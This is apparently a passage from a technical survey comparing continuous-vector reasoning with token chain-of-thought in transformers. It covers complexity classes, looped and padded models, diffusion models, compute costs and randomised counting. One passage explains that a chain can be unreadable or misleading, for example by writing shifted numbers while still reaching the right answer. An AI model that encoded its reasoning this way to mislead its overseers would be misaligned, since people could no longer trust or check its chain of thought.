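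Many of a vector's nominal bits also seem to matter little in practice. Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers often perform almost as well with 8-bit activations as with 16-bit ones, even though this halves the nominal capacity. Training doesn't ensure that a model stores anything useful in its reasoning vectors. When Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to reason in vectors and rewarded only correct final answers, the model did no better than it did without reasoning steps.

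Packing fewer tokens into each vector does work. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), models doing multiplication used one vector for each intermediate number instead of writing it digit by digit, and they were almost as accurate as with the full chain. Each number would have taken only a handful of tokens, far fewer than a vector can hold in theory.

### Why stored activations do not widen the channel

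To save time, a transformer that writes tokens also stores the keys and values that each layer computed at every earlier position. In a model with 32 layers, each with 4,096 coordinates for keys and 4,096 for values, at 16 bits per coordinate, these take up about 4.2 million bits per position, far more than one continuous thought.

However, the model could recompute everything in this store from the tokens, as *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out. Deleting the store would slow the model down but wouldn't change the chain it writes. Because the prompt and tokens determine the stored activations, a given prompt followed by $T$ tokens allows at most $|V|^T$ different stores. Each new token therefore adds at most 16.6 bits of information to the store, however many bits the hardware sets aside for it.

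A continuous chain is a fixed function of the prompt, so it adds no information, and neither does a token chain that always takes the most probable token. The relevant measure is how much sequential work it takes to recover what the model has already computed. Given the tokens, one pass rebuilds all the stored activations, because every position goes through the same fixed number of layers in parallel. Rebuilding the tenth continuous thought from the prompt takes ten passes, one after another.

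Stored activations are also available only to layers above the one that computed them. A later position can read what layer 5 computed at an earlier position only in layer 6 or above, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a token. Suppose a model is shuffling five objects and its only tokens are the digits 1 to 5. Even if its last layer computes the whole new arrangement, the first layer of the next pass receives only one digit of it. The model can copy the remaining digits from its stored activations over the next few steps if there are layers above the one that computed them, but it can't run the arrangement through the whole network again until the digits are in the text.

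### From a whole frontier to one machine word

The number of tokens needed to replace a continuous thought depends on how many of the thought's bits the computation needs. In graph search, a thought has to record a set of vertices, which takes up to $n$ bits for a graph with $n$ vertices. A token chain can record the same search by listing each reachable vertex once, when it is found. To find the next vertex, the transformer has to find an edge from a listed vertex to an unlisted one. This is a TC⁰ problem, and Li, Liu and colleagues showed in 2024 that transformers with log precision and polynomial width can do one TC⁰ computation per token, so one pass is enough. The search then takes at most $n$ tokens if every vertex has its own token, or about $n\log_2 n$ if the tokens are single bits.

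For a graph with 1,000 vertices and a diameter of ten, this is about 1,000 tokens against ten thoughts. The ratio is 100 to 1, much smaller than the usual comparison with $n^2$ tokens suggests. It equals the average number of vertices the search discovers per round, so the gap disappears on graphs that don't branch.

The advantage shrinks further when the width can't grow with the graph. The table leaves out constant factors.

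| Form of one step | Bits it carries | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Vector, polynomial width, log-precision | Polynomial in $n$ | Any set of vertices |
| Vector, width $\log^2 n$, fixed precision | $\log^2 n$ | About $\log n$ vertex names |
| Vector, fixed width, log-precision | $\log n$ | One vertex name |
| Token, one for each vertex | $\log n$ | One vertex name |
| Token, fixed vocabulary | Constant | One symbol |

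A single thought, stored as a fixed-width vector with log-precision, can take only polynomially many values, but there are $2^n$ sets of vertices, so many different frontiers must share the same vector. Each thought holds about one machine word, the group of bits that a computer processes in one instruction. The chain can hold more because earlier thoughts stay in the context. If the model kept only its latest thought, it would have logarithmic working memory and could not solve every problem in P unless L and P (or their versions with a separate program for each input length) were equal.

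The size of the input determines whether a trained model behaves like a wide or a narrow one. If a model could write thoughts as dense as the vectors that Kuratov and colleagues fitted, one thought could record any subset of the vertices in a graph of about 4,900 vertices, but not in a graph of a million.

### Running textbook algorithms

A vector that holds one machine word can still be useful. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) measures its value on the Word RAM, a standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer. The memory is a row of numbered cells, each holding a word of $w$ bits. In one step, the machine can read or write any cell, or add, multiply or compare two words. If a program takes $t$ steps on an input of length $n$, $w$ is on the order of $\log(n+t)$, just enough for a word to hold the address of any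 cell the program can reach.

Textbooks state the speed of algorithms in Word RAM steps. For example, sorting $n$ items takes on the order of $n\log n$ steps. A Turing machine is slower because its head must move along the tape to reach a cell, and one trip can take as many steps as the program has run so far. Imitating $t$ Word RAM steps on a Turing machine can therefore take on the order of $t^2$ steps, and the token chains that Merrill and Sabharwal construct have the same slowdown. Leaving constants aside, sorting 1,000 items takes about 10,000 steps on the Word RAM and could take 100 million tokens in such a chain.

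With a fixed vocabulary, a chain can't always use just one token per instruction. An instruction can produce a new word of $w$ bits, and a token holds a constant number of bits, so writing down $t$ words takes on the order of $t\,w$ tokens. Li, Svete and colleagues argue for this lower bound informally. It applies to chains that write out every word, and a cleverer chain might leave some out. In practice, each word takes few tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 14-bit word from the sorting example fits into one token, and a 64-bit word fits into four.

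#### With tokens and a wider model

Their first theorem comes close to this bound with ordinary tokens. The chain logs each change to the memory as a marker followed by the cell's address and new value, both in binary. To read a cell, the model finds the most recent entry with the right address and copies the value. The machine's registers and its program counter, which holds the number of the current instruction, are also cells in this memory.

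For each instruction, the model looks up the program counter, fetches the instruction and its inputs, computes the result, and writes the new log entries one token at a time. An instruction that changes $K$ cells takes $2Kw+3K+1$ tokens. Most change two cells, one for the result and one for the program counter, so with 14-bit words they take 63 tokens each. Multiplication and division take more tokens because the model uses the long methods taught in school, which take about $w$ rounds of simple instructions.

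This model has fixed precision but width on the order of $w^2$. It uses $w$ attention heads, one per bit, to collect a word at one position, and each head needs a width of about $w$ to find its bit by position. The model therefore needs new parameters as inputs and chains get longer. It uses unique hard attention, with ties going to the latest position.

#### With continuous thoughts and a fixed width

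The second theorem uses continuous thoughts, log-precision and a fixed width, with one set of weights for all lengths. Its setup differs slightly from Coconut's in that each step outputs both a token and a vector. The vector stores numbers in the four-coordinate code $\phi$ from Merrill and Sabharwal's Turing machine simulation, so a log entry takes one vector instead of dozens of tokens.

The model can easily check whether two codes stand for the same number, but it can't read the number's bits directly from its code, so it extracts them one at a time, starting with the last. From the code for $v$, attention finds the code for $v/2$ rounded down, and comparing the two gives the last bit. The model writes this bit as a token and passes the halved number on in the vector. For 13, it writes 1, 0, 1 and 1, and passes on 6, 3, 1 and 0.

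Once the bits are in the text, the chain carries out the instruction as a small Turing machine would. It then turns the result back into a code by repeatedly halving a running value and adding the next bit. For 13, the running value goes from 0 to 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.625, and doubling it three times gives 13. Each step needs the number from the previous step, which the vector supplies.

A third theorem proves the same result using tokens and a recurrent layer, whose internal state passes from each position to the next. The table compares the three constructions with the older approach, which goes through a Turing machine.

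| Model | Width | Precision | Steps for $t$ instructions, no multiplication or division | Steps with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, through a Turing machine | Fixed | Logarithmic | $t^2$ | $t^2$ |
| Tokens, direct | $\log^2(n+t)$ | Fixed | $t\log t$ | $t\log^2 t$ |
| Continuous thoughts with tokens | Fixed | Logarithmic | $t\log t$ | $t\log^2 t$ |
| Tokens with a recurrent layer | Fixed | Logarithmic | $t\log t$ | $t\log^2 t$ |

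The continuous chain takes as many steps as the wider token model, up to constant factors, so vectors here reduce the width needed but not the number of steps. Li, Svete and colleagues leave open whether a plain transformer with tokens and a fixed width could do as well. It would have to turn codes into bits and back without passing on the halved numbers, and nobody knows how to do this. Even if it is impossible, vectors speed up Word RAM programs at most roughly quadratically, because the plain transformer can always simulate these programs by way of a Turing machine.

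### Polynomially many steps

Neither the narrow vectors nor the wide ones let a model solve new problems if both chains may take polynomially many steps. Suppose that the width, the precision and the number of thoughts $T$ are all polynomial in the input length, and that each length may have its own weights. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A thought is a finite string of bits. Its length is the width times the precision, which is polynomial.
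2. One pass is a circuit of polynomial size. It performs polynomially many additions, multiplications, exponentials and roundings, and a polynomial-size circuit can do each of these to the required precision. The weights are constants built into the circuit.
3. As in the proof for TC$^k$, stacking the circuits for the $T$ passes gives one circuit for the whole chain. Its size is polynomial, so every problem that the chain solves is in P/poly.
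4. A token chain can evaluate this circuit. By Li, Liu and colleagues' construction, it needs one token per gate, so the number of tokens is polynomial.
5. Continuous thoughts can in turn evaluate any circuit of polynomial size, by Xu and Sato's construction, so they can solve everything that token chains can.

Both kinds of chain therefore solve exactly the problems in P/poly, and this result doesn't depend on any conjecture about complexity classes. It doesn't rule out a large difference in speed, since a chain of $n$ thoughts and a chain of $n^5$ tokens both count as polynomial.

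If a single simple algorithm must produce the weights for all input lengths, the same reasoning gives P instead of P/poly. An ordinary computer can run the algorithm to get the weights and then simulate the chain in polynomial time. Conversely, both kinds of chain can solve every problem in P. A chain of tokens can do so by simulating a Turing machine, and a chain of continuous thoughts by running a Word RAM program.

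### Unlimited precision

The first step of this argument fails if a coordinate can have infinitely many digits. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied recurrent networks that compute with exact numbers and, like a continuous chain, feed their results back in at every step. They proved that networks of fixed size with rational weights can solve exactly the problems in P in polynomially many steps. With arbitrary real weights, they can solve exactly the problems in P/poly in polynomially many steps.

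The extra problems come from information stored in the digits of a weight. For example, suppose the $n$-th binary digit of a weight is 1 if Turing machine number $n$ halts and 0 otherwise. The network can read the digits in order by repeatedly doubling the number, then reading and removing the digit before the point. From 0.1011… it gets 1.011…, reads the 1, and continues with 0.011…. After $n$ steps it can output whether machine $n$ halts. No algorithm can compute this weight, so nobody could build the network.

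This example doesn't favour vectors over tokens, because a token chain with exact arithmetic and the same weight could also find the digits. It would write down each digit and subtract those already written to find the next. Unlimited precision also only serves the same purpose as having separate weights for each input length, and token chains with such weights can already compute everything in P/poly.

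Continuous thoughts would gain more if the network could also multiply thoughts by themselves. Squaring a number roughly doubles its number of digits, so after 50 squarings a thought could have more than $10^{15}$ digits, far too many for a token to carry. Arnold Schönhage showed in 1979 that a machine able to multiply and divide whole numbers of any size in one step can decide satisfiability in polynomially many steps, which ordinary computers probably can't. In the networks that Siegelmann and Sontag studied, the number of digits that matter grows only in proportion to the number of steps, because those networks multiply only by fixed weights.

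In their survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) call infinite precision unrealistic for current architectures. A 16-bit number runs out of digits after at most 16 doublings. Analogue hardware, which represents numbers as physical quantities such as voltages, would not help. To read the hundredth binary digit of a voltage, a device would have to measure it to about one part in $10^{30}$, and electrical noise is far larger than that.

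### The price of reasoning in tokens

The argument for polynomial chains spends one token on every logic gate, which is very wasteful. A token chain can imitate a continuous chain much more cheaply by copying each thought into a block of tokens. This takes a transformer with a few more layers and enough extra width:

1. At the last token of a block, the lowest layers gather the block's tokens and reassemble the thought.
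2. The middle layers are the original transformer. They compute the next thought from this one and the earlier ones.
3. The top layers write the new thought out as the next block, one token at a time. They take its contents from the stored activations, so the model doesn't have to compute it again for each token.

The number of tokens needed to copy a thought is the number of bits in the thought divided by the number of bits in a token. For the 65,536-bit vector, that is about 3,900 tokens per thought, or 390,000 for a chain of 100 thoughts. The context gets longer by the same factor, so each token also has more positions to attend to. If only 4,900 bits of each thought mattered and the model could isolate them, 300 tokens per thought would be enough. A chain designed for the task can use even fewer, as in the graph search above, where about 100 tokens replaced each thought.

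Passing information between steps as tokens therefore makes some computations much longer, but not impossible. Experiments in *Lost in Transmission* (2025), which introduced the BAPO model of limited communication, suggest that the language models of the time could combine only a small, constant amount of information from different parts of a prompt in one pass. A chain of thought can break a problem that needs more into steps that each need little. Tomlinson and colleagues state formally that this works for every problem an algorithm can decide, provided the chain can be long enough.

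A token chain that imitates vectors also need not make sense to a human reader. In the copying scheme above, each token stands for an arbitrary group of about 16 bits, so if the tokens were English words, the chain would look like a random list of them. Levy and colleagues give a simpler example, a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 by using earlier terms to find the next one. The program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead anyone who took these for the actual terms, but it would still answer 42 after subtracting 10 from the last number.

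*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* reports another experiment, in which models were trained on chains cut down to little more than their intermediate results. The shortened chains were unreadable as explanations, but the models still performed well and sometimes beat models trained on the full chains.

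## Loops, padding and parallel tokens: whether continuity is what helps

In continuous chain of thought, the states are real-valued, each step passes on many bits, and the last layer's output feeds back into the first layer. Token chains also feed output back to the first layer, but each token carries only about 17 bits. Several other models have some of these properties and lack others, so comparing them shows which properties the theorems depend on.

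### One loop for each token

As Xu and Sato report, Saunshi and colleagues proved in 2025 that a looped transformer can simulate a deterministic token chain in the same number of steps. The construction adds a blank position after the prompt for each token the chain would write. In the first loop, the last position of the prompt computes the first token as it would in the chain, and the first blank copies it. In the second loop, the first blank computes the second token, and the second blank copies it. Attention ignores positions that are still blank. After $T$ loops, the blanks hold the chain's $T$ tokens.

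The theorem assumes a width that grows linearly and an extra masking step in attention, as Svete and Sabharwal (2025) note in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*. But it doesn't rely on real-valued states, because each loop only has to pass ordinary tokens to the next.

Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, move only part of the chain into loops. Their model runs $L$ loops on the newest position before it writes each token. It simulates a machine whose memory is a set of queues. At every step, the machine removes one symbol from the front of each queue and adds one at the back. To simulate a Turing machine that takes $t$ steps and uses $s$ cells, the model writes on the order of $t\,s^{1/k}/L$ tokens and uses a context window on the order of $s/L$ positions, both $L$ times smaller than without loops. Here $k$ is any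 fixed whole number, and a larger $k$ requires more attention heads.

Each loop stores its keys and values in its own cache, which later positions can read only during the same loop. Suppose a queue holds seven symbols and the model runs three loops per token. The machine added the front symbol six steps ago. Each token covers three steps, so this symbol is exactly two positions back, in the current loop's cache. With eight symbols in the queue, it would be in another loop's cache, which the model couldn't read during the current loop. Zhou and Lu therefore make every queue length one more than a multiple of $L$.

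This saves tokens but not sequential work, since the number of loops equals the number of tokens the simulation would need without looping. Total memory doesn't shrink either, because each position now has $L$ caches. Zhou and Lu also assume that the caches already contain the input, and they don't count the work of putting it there. Each loop passes on only the machine's state and a fixed number of symbols, so feeding back a few bits from the last layer hides the chain but doesn't shorten it.

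### Logarithmically many loops

Loops save steps when the model updates many positions at once. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that on the order of $\log n$ loops are enough to solve directed graph reachability and to recognise any regular language, which includes tracking repeated shuffles of five objects. Under the usual conjectures, a token chain must grow faster than $\log n$ to solve these problems, and a model with neither a chain nor loops would need width that grows faster than any polynomial, so adding bits is not a practical substitute for feeding results back.

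For regular languages, the model combines results from different positions in groups, and it must compute which other positions each position reads. This requires division, and Merrill and Sabharwal show that seven layers can divide small whole numbers and find the remainder. One model with fixed weights and a fixed width therefore works for inputs of any length, whereas Xu and Sato's construction for continuous thoughts needs a separate, wider model for each length.

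Merrill and Sabharwal also translate their theorems into layer counts for ordinary transformers. By their estimate, 32 layers can handle strings of up to 107 symbols and graphs of up to 128 vertices, and 80 layers can handle 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion vertices. That is four more layers each time the string length doubles and two more each time the number of vertices doubles. In their experiments on regular languages, the depth models needed to learn the task also grew logarithmically.

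They call the limits for 80 layers practically unbounded, but for graphs this doesn't account for the padding the input needs. The reachability construction adds on the order of $n^3$ blank tokens to an input of length $n$, according to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025). That is enough for every choice of three vertices to have its own position, so one loop can do a full round of the distance-doubling circuit described earlier. A graph with 128 vertices needs about two million blank tokens, and one with 2.1 billion vertices would need about $10^{28}$.

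### Blank tokens as working space

Padding by itself is a useful test because blank tokens carry no information. The model doesn't generate them and can process all of them in a single pass, so they add working space but no sequential steps.

Suppose the model has to decide whether any symbol occurs twice in a string of four. It adds $4^2=16$ blanks, one for each ordered pair of positions, numbered from 0 to 15. Dividing a blank's number by 4 gives its two positions as the quotient and remainder, so blank 6 compares the symbols at positions 1 and 2 (counting from 0). A blank that pairs a position with itself counts as no match. A later layer averages the sixteen results, and an average above $1/32$ means that at least one pair matched. To test whether most pairs match, the model compares the average with $1/2$.

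With $n^k$ blanks, the model can check statements about $k$ positions at a time. Every problem in uniform TC⁰ can be written as such a statement for some fixed $k$, so transformers with polynomially many blanks can solve all of these problems. Uniform TC⁰ was already known to be an upper limit for these transformers, so they solve exactly the problems in it. A long enough token chain can take a transformer beyond this limit, unless TC⁰ equals P.

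Adding $\log^k n$ loops raises the power of these models to exactly uniform TC$^k$ for every $k\ge 1$, the level that continuous thoughts of polynomial width reach in the same number of steps. The proof uses translations between problems. Every problem in NL has a simple translation into graph reachability, which a logarithmic number of loops can solve. Padded transformers can carry out simple translations in a fixed number of layers, so a logarithmic number of loops is enough for all of NL, and therefore for any translation that an algorithm with logarithmic memory can perform. Any problem in uniform TC$^k$ can be translated this way into evaluating a circuit written out in the prompt, which the model can do in $\log^k n$ loops.

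The model's width stays fixed, so the theorem doesn't need one very large vector. The model still passes on polynomially many bits per loop, but spreads them over polynomially many positions, each holding only about $\log n$ bits.

### How fine the numbers must be

Svete and colleagues vary the precision of padded looped transformers. If each coordinate has a fixed number of bits, transformers with $\log^k n$ loops solve exactly the problems in uniform AC$^k$. With log-precision, they solve exactly those in uniform TC$^k$, and raising the precision to any polynomial number of bits does not enlarge this class. At fixed precision, the width must grow with $\log n$ so that the model can distinguish positions.

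The difference between the two levels is small. A circuit of depth $O(\log n)$ can replace each majority gate, so TC$^k$ is contained in AC$^{k+1}$. A model with fixed precision can therefore make up for its coarser numbers with at most about $\log n$ times as many loops. For an input of 1,000 symbols, that is a factor of about ten, ignoring constants.

A coordinate with a fixed number of bits has finitely many possible values, so a single token could represent it. The most direct test of whether continuity helps is to replace each vector with tokens, one per coordinate.

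### Many discrete tokens at once

Masked diffusion models start from a sequence of mask symbols and replace some of them with tokens at each step. Unlike a token chain, they can write many tokens at once and attend in both directions. Svete and Sabharwal study an idealised version in which a planner chooses the positions to fill, a predictor fills them, and the model may also rewrite tokens it has already written. The planner and predictor are both transformers with fixed precision and logarithmic width.

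These diffusion models can provably solve the same problems as padded looped transformers in the same number of steps. A looped transformer, given the same random noise, can imitate the diffusion model without extra positions. To imitate a looped transformer, the diffusion model writes each vector as a block of tokens, one for each coordinate. This multiplies the number of positions by the width $D$, which is only about $\log n$ here. With polynomially many positions and $\log^k n$ steps, the diffusion model therefore solves exactly the problems in uniform AC$^k$, even though it passes only discrete tokens from one step to the next.

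A parallel model can recognize regular languages in on the order of $\log n$ steps, using on the order of $n$ output positions. For example, it can multiply a sequence of permutations of five objects by combining them in pairs and writing all the products of each round at the same time. Ordinary token chains with that few steps probably can't solve this problem. In another of Svete and Sabharwal's examples, a parallel model evaluates an arithmetic expression in three steps instead of the eleven that a sequential model takes.

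Which positions a model fills first affects what it can compute. A model that fills positions at random and predicts every position perfectly must be able to compute the final answer in one pass, because it may have to fill in that answer first. Svete and Sabharwal prove that such a model can't solve anything outside AC⁰. Choosing positions helps because the model can solve easy subproblems first. They expect the planning in their constructions to be hard to learn because it involves division and remainders, whose results the constructions read from the position embeddings.

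Svete and Sabharwal leave open exactly what these models could solve with a stronger predictor, but TC$^k$ is a natural guess. A majority gate outputs one bit, which fits in one token. A log-precision predictor could compute a whole layer of these gates in one step and write the results as tokens, without passing on real numbers.

### Which of the three properties the theorems need

The table compares what the models can solve in $\log^k n$ steps for $k\ge 1$, ignoring differences in uniformity. The last two columns, bits and problems, matter most because the models with discrete states appear at both ends.

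| Model | State between steps | Bits passed on per step | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding without loops, log-precision | None | None | TC⁰ |
| Token chain, log-precision | One token | Constant | At most TC$^{k-1}$ |
| Masked diffusion, fixed precision | Many tokens | Polynomial | AC$^k$ |
| Padded loops, fixed precision | Many coarse vectors | Polynomial | AC$^k$ |
| Padded loops, log-precision | Many fine vectors | Polynomial | TC$^k$ |
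| Continuous thoughts, log-precision | One very wide vector | Polynomial | TC$^k$ |

A transformer must feed results back into itself to solve any problem outside TC⁰, provided that the usual conjectures hold. To solve such problems in few steps, it must also pass on many bits at each step, although a long enough token chain can solve every problem in the table. It does not need real-valued states to solve them, even in few steps. AC$^k$ contains TC$^{k-1}$, so even the fixed-precision diffusion models can do at least as much as log-precision token chains with the same number of steps.

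### Several tokens merged into one vector

The trained models in *MUX* use vectors that need not hold more than a short piece of text. Each vector learns to represent a span of an ordinary chain of thought, such as one calculation. For a span of tokens $r_1,\dots,r_S$, the training target is

$$\mathrm{mux}(r)=\sum_{j=1}^{S}\alpha_j\,\mathrm{onehot}(r_j),\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{w_j}{\sum_{\ell} w_\ell},$$

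where $\mathrm{onehot}(r_j)$ is a list with a 1 for token $r_j$ and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. In the version with geometric weights, $w_j=0.9^{\,j-1}$.

In the span 3 + 3 = 6, the five weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656, which sum to 4.095. The token 3 occurs in the first and third places, so its share is $1.81/4.095\approx 0.442$. No other set of places gives this total, so one can recover the order of the tokens exactly. With equal weights, the target would show that 3 occurs twice but not where. Geometric weights work for every span length if the ratio is a rational number between 0 and 1. At 32-bit precision, a ratio of 0.9 was enough for the spans in the experiments, which had at most 11 tokens.

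The model uses these targets only in training. A softmax layer converts each hidden vector into a distribution over the vocabulary, and the training loss measures how far this distribution is from the target. When answering questions, the model feeds the hidden vector itself back as input, so its chain of thought consists of continuous vectors that imitate discrete text.

The theorem on parallel search uses equal weights because the order of the vertices in a frontier doesn't matter. It guarantees a sequence of vectors with three properties: each vector depends only on the previous one and the graph, one can read off the current frontier and all the vertices found so far, and one can recover the training target to any desired accuracy. This is weaker than Zhu and colleagues' theorem because it doesn't limit the size of the transformer that computes each vector from the last. A string of bits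 marking the vertices in the two sets would also have the first two properties, so the theorem is not evidence that the search needs real numbers.

The table gives accuracies on two search tasks. One is the minimum non-negative sum task of Gozeten and colleagues. The other is to decide whether five numbers from 1 to 5, taken in order, can make 24 using addition, subtraction and multiplication.

| Method | Minimum non-negative sum | Game of 24 |
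|---|---|---|
| No chain | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| Discrete chain | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Coconut | 92.8% | 78.6% |
| Gozeten and colleagues' soft tokens | 98.9% | 85.0% |
| MUX | 99.6% | 88.7% |

On the second task, Coconut did worse than the discrete chain, so feeding back vectors was not enough. The results on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, also depended on the training targets. GPT-2 reached 48.1% with six MUX vectors, compared with 34.1% for Coconut and 44.1% for a discrete chain. In a test that varied how many of the six vectors had a target, accuracy rose from 32.7% with none to 48.2% with all six. With MUX, the two largest models, which have 3 and 8 billion parameters, beat discrete chains on some other sets of maths problems but not on GSM8K, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.1% with MUX and 71.7% with a discrete chain.

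### Sixty-four invented tokens

Chains can also become much shorter without vectors. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, added 64 new tokens with no prior meaning to the vocabularies of existing models and trained the models to reason in them. At first, the new tokens could attend to a written chain of thought, but the answer could attend only to the prompt and the new tokens, so any useful information from the written chain had to pass through the new tokens. The models then learned to produce these tokens from the prompt alone and were refined with reinforcement learning.

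The table compares this method, called Abstract Chain-of-Thought, with ordinary chains trained in a similar way. The model is Qwen3-8B with its built-in thinking mode off, and the token counts include the written response.

| Test | Ordinary chain | Tokens | Abstract chain | Tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 92.6% | 1,671 | 90.8% | 144 | 11.6 times |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5% | 1,382 | 50.5% | 174 | 7.9 times |
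| AIME 2025 (harder competition maths) | 25.6% | 9,343 | 24.4% | 3,438 | 2.7 times |

An abstract chain has at most 128 of the new tokens, each carrying at most 6 bits. The whole chain therefore carries at most 768 bits, less than a sixth of what Kuratov and colleagues stored in a single vector. On MATH-500, shuffling the tokens reduced accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, close to the original model's 82.4%. A version with meaningless pause tokens in place of the chain scored 78.6%, which suggests that the choice of tokens matters and not just the extra positions, although that version was also trained differently.

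These results show that ordinary chains contain a lot of text the model doesn't need, but they don't show that 128 tokens can replace any long computation. On AIME, at least 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens must be ordinary text in the response, so much of the reasoning may still take place there.

### What one step costs

A loop and a token each count as one step in the theorems, but they can require very different amounts of computation. On short texts, most of the time it takes to generate a token goes into reading the model's weights from memory. A loop uses the weights at every position but also reads them only once, which fits Xu and Sato's argument that a loop and a token take comparable time.

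How far this holds depends on the length of the text. Take a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, and the 32-layer store of keys and values from the previous section. Suppose that the chip performs $10^{15}$ operations and reads $3\times10^{12}$ bytes per second, and that the slower of the two determines the time. For a text of 1,000 positions, a rough estimate gives:

| One step | Operations | Data read | Time |
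|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 16 billion | 16.5 GB | 5.5 ms |
| Continuous thought | 16 billion | 16.5 GB | 5.5 ms |
| Loop or diffusion step over all positions | 16 trillion | 16 GB | 16 ms |

The loop does a thousand times as much arithmetic as the token but takes only three times as long. Below about 330 positions, which includes the short inputs in Xu and Sato's experiments, the times are nearly equal. At 100,000 positions, a token takes about 23 milliseconds and a loop about seven seconds, mostly because attention compares every pair of positions. Each token also takes less time when a server handles many requests together, because the server reads the weights once for all of them.

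Loops can still be much faster overall if they save enough steps. Combining 100,000 permutations in pairs takes 17 rounds. At one loop per round, this takes about two minutes, compared with about 50 minutes for a chain of 100,000 tokens. However, the loops do roughly twelve times as much arithmetic.

For reachability, the padding reverses the result. With two million blanks for a 128-vertex graph, a single loop of this model would take about 39 minutes, while a search written out in 1,000 tokens would take about six seconds. Zhu and colleagues' construction avoids the padding by holding the whole frontier in one vector. Its content and buffers need 399 coordinates for 128 vertices, and each continuous thought takes about as much compute as a token.

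## What choosing a token adds: random sampling and error correction

A model that feeds its vector back does not choose a token. Choosing a token can be random, so the same prompt can lead to different chains. Choosing a token also replaces the model's vector with an exact entry from a fixed list, which removes small errors. Theorists have claimed both effects as advantages of tokens over vectors.

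### Counting by sampling

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of clauses, where each clause is an AND of variables or their negations. For example, "x, or both y and z" is a DNF formula, and five of the eight ways to set its three variables make it true. Finding one satisfying assignment is easy for any DNF formula, since it only has to satisfy one clause. Counting them exactly is hard because the same assignment can satisfy several clauses. A fast exact counting method would also solve satisfiability, because an AND of ORs has a satisfying assignment exactly when its negation, a DNF formula, is false for at least one assignment.

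The simplest way to estimate the number of satisfying assignments is to try random assignments and multiply the fraction that satisfy the formula by $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of variables. This fails when satisfying assignments are rare. If the formula is an AND of 50 variables, only one of the roughly $10^{15}$ assignments satisfies it, and a million random tries will almost certainly miss it.

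Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a better method in 1983:

1. Count the assignments that satisfy each clause separately. In the example, four assignments satisfy "x" and two satisfy "y and z", which makes six pairs of a clause and an assignment.
2. Pick one of these pairs at random. To do this, pick a clause with probability proportional to its count, then pick a random assignment that satisfies it.
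3. Accept the pair if the assignment does not satisfy any earlier clause in the formula.
4. Repeat this many times, then multiply the share of accepted pairs by the total number of pairs.

The assignment that sets all three variables to true occurs in two pairs, but the method accepts only the one with "x", so it accepts five of the six pairs. If a run accepts 840 of 1,000 sampled pairs, the estimate is $0.84 \times 6 = 5.04$.

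In a formula with $m$ clauses, each assignment occurs in at most $m$ pairs, so the method accepts at least one pair in $m$ on average, however rare the satisfying assignments are. By a standard bound, $3m\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples keep the relative error within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This number doesn't depend on how many variables the formula has. With ten clauses, about 16,000 samples are enough to keep the error within 10% with 99% probability.

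A fully polynomial-time randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS) for a function $f$ is an algorithm that gives this kind of guarantee for any accuracy. For every input $x$ and every $\varepsilon,\delta>0$, it outputs an estimate $\hat f(x)$ with

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat f(x)-f(x)|\le\varepsilon f(x)\,\big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

and its running time is polynomial in the length of $x$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) is the deterministic version. Its estimate is always within the stated error, and its running time is polynomial in the length of $x$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Xu and Sato point out that DNF counting has an FPRAS but no known FPTAS.

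A counting problem has no FPRAS if deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete, unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP (Bakali, 2018, *On randomized counting versus randomised decision*). This is because an estimate within 10% of zero has to be zero, so a good estimate also reveals whether there are any solutions. The result rules out an FPRAS for counting the solutions of general formulas, but not of DNF formulas.

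### Why random tokens should help

Xu and Sato use approximate counting to prove a result in favour of tokens. They compare models that write an answer token by token and may reason before each answer token. All the models pick their answer tokens at random from the probabilities they compute. A token chain also picks its reasoning tokens at random, whereas in Coconut and looped transformers the reasoning is a fixed function of the prompt and the answer so far. All the models have log-precision, polynomially many steps and one set of weights for all input lengths. The argument has four steps:

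1. A token chain can run any randomised algorithm. Nowak and colleagues proved in 2024 that a chain with random tokens can reproduce the output distribution of any polynomial-time Turing machine that flips coins. It can therefore run any FPRAS.
2. Some counting problems break down into smaller copies of themselves. Setting x to false turns the example into "y and z", which is another DNF formula. For these problems, called self-reducible, an FPRAS can also count the solutions that start with any given choices.
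3. An ordinary computer can simulate a continuous chain without random numbers in polynomial time. If one could read an accurate estimate from the chain's last vector for every input, the simulation would be an FPTAS.
4. Some self-reducible problem has an FPRAS but no FPTAS. This is an assumption. If it is true, token chains can approximate the counts for this problem and continuous chains can't.

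The result extends from counts to probability distributions. Suppose a model has to write a random satisfying assignment of "x, or both y and z", with all five equally likely. Four of them set x to true, so the first token must be "true" with probability 4/5. If x is true, y and z are each true with probability 1/2, so each of these four assignments has probability $4/5\times1/2\times1/2=1/5$. If x is false, y and z must both be true, so the fifth assignment also has probability 1/5.

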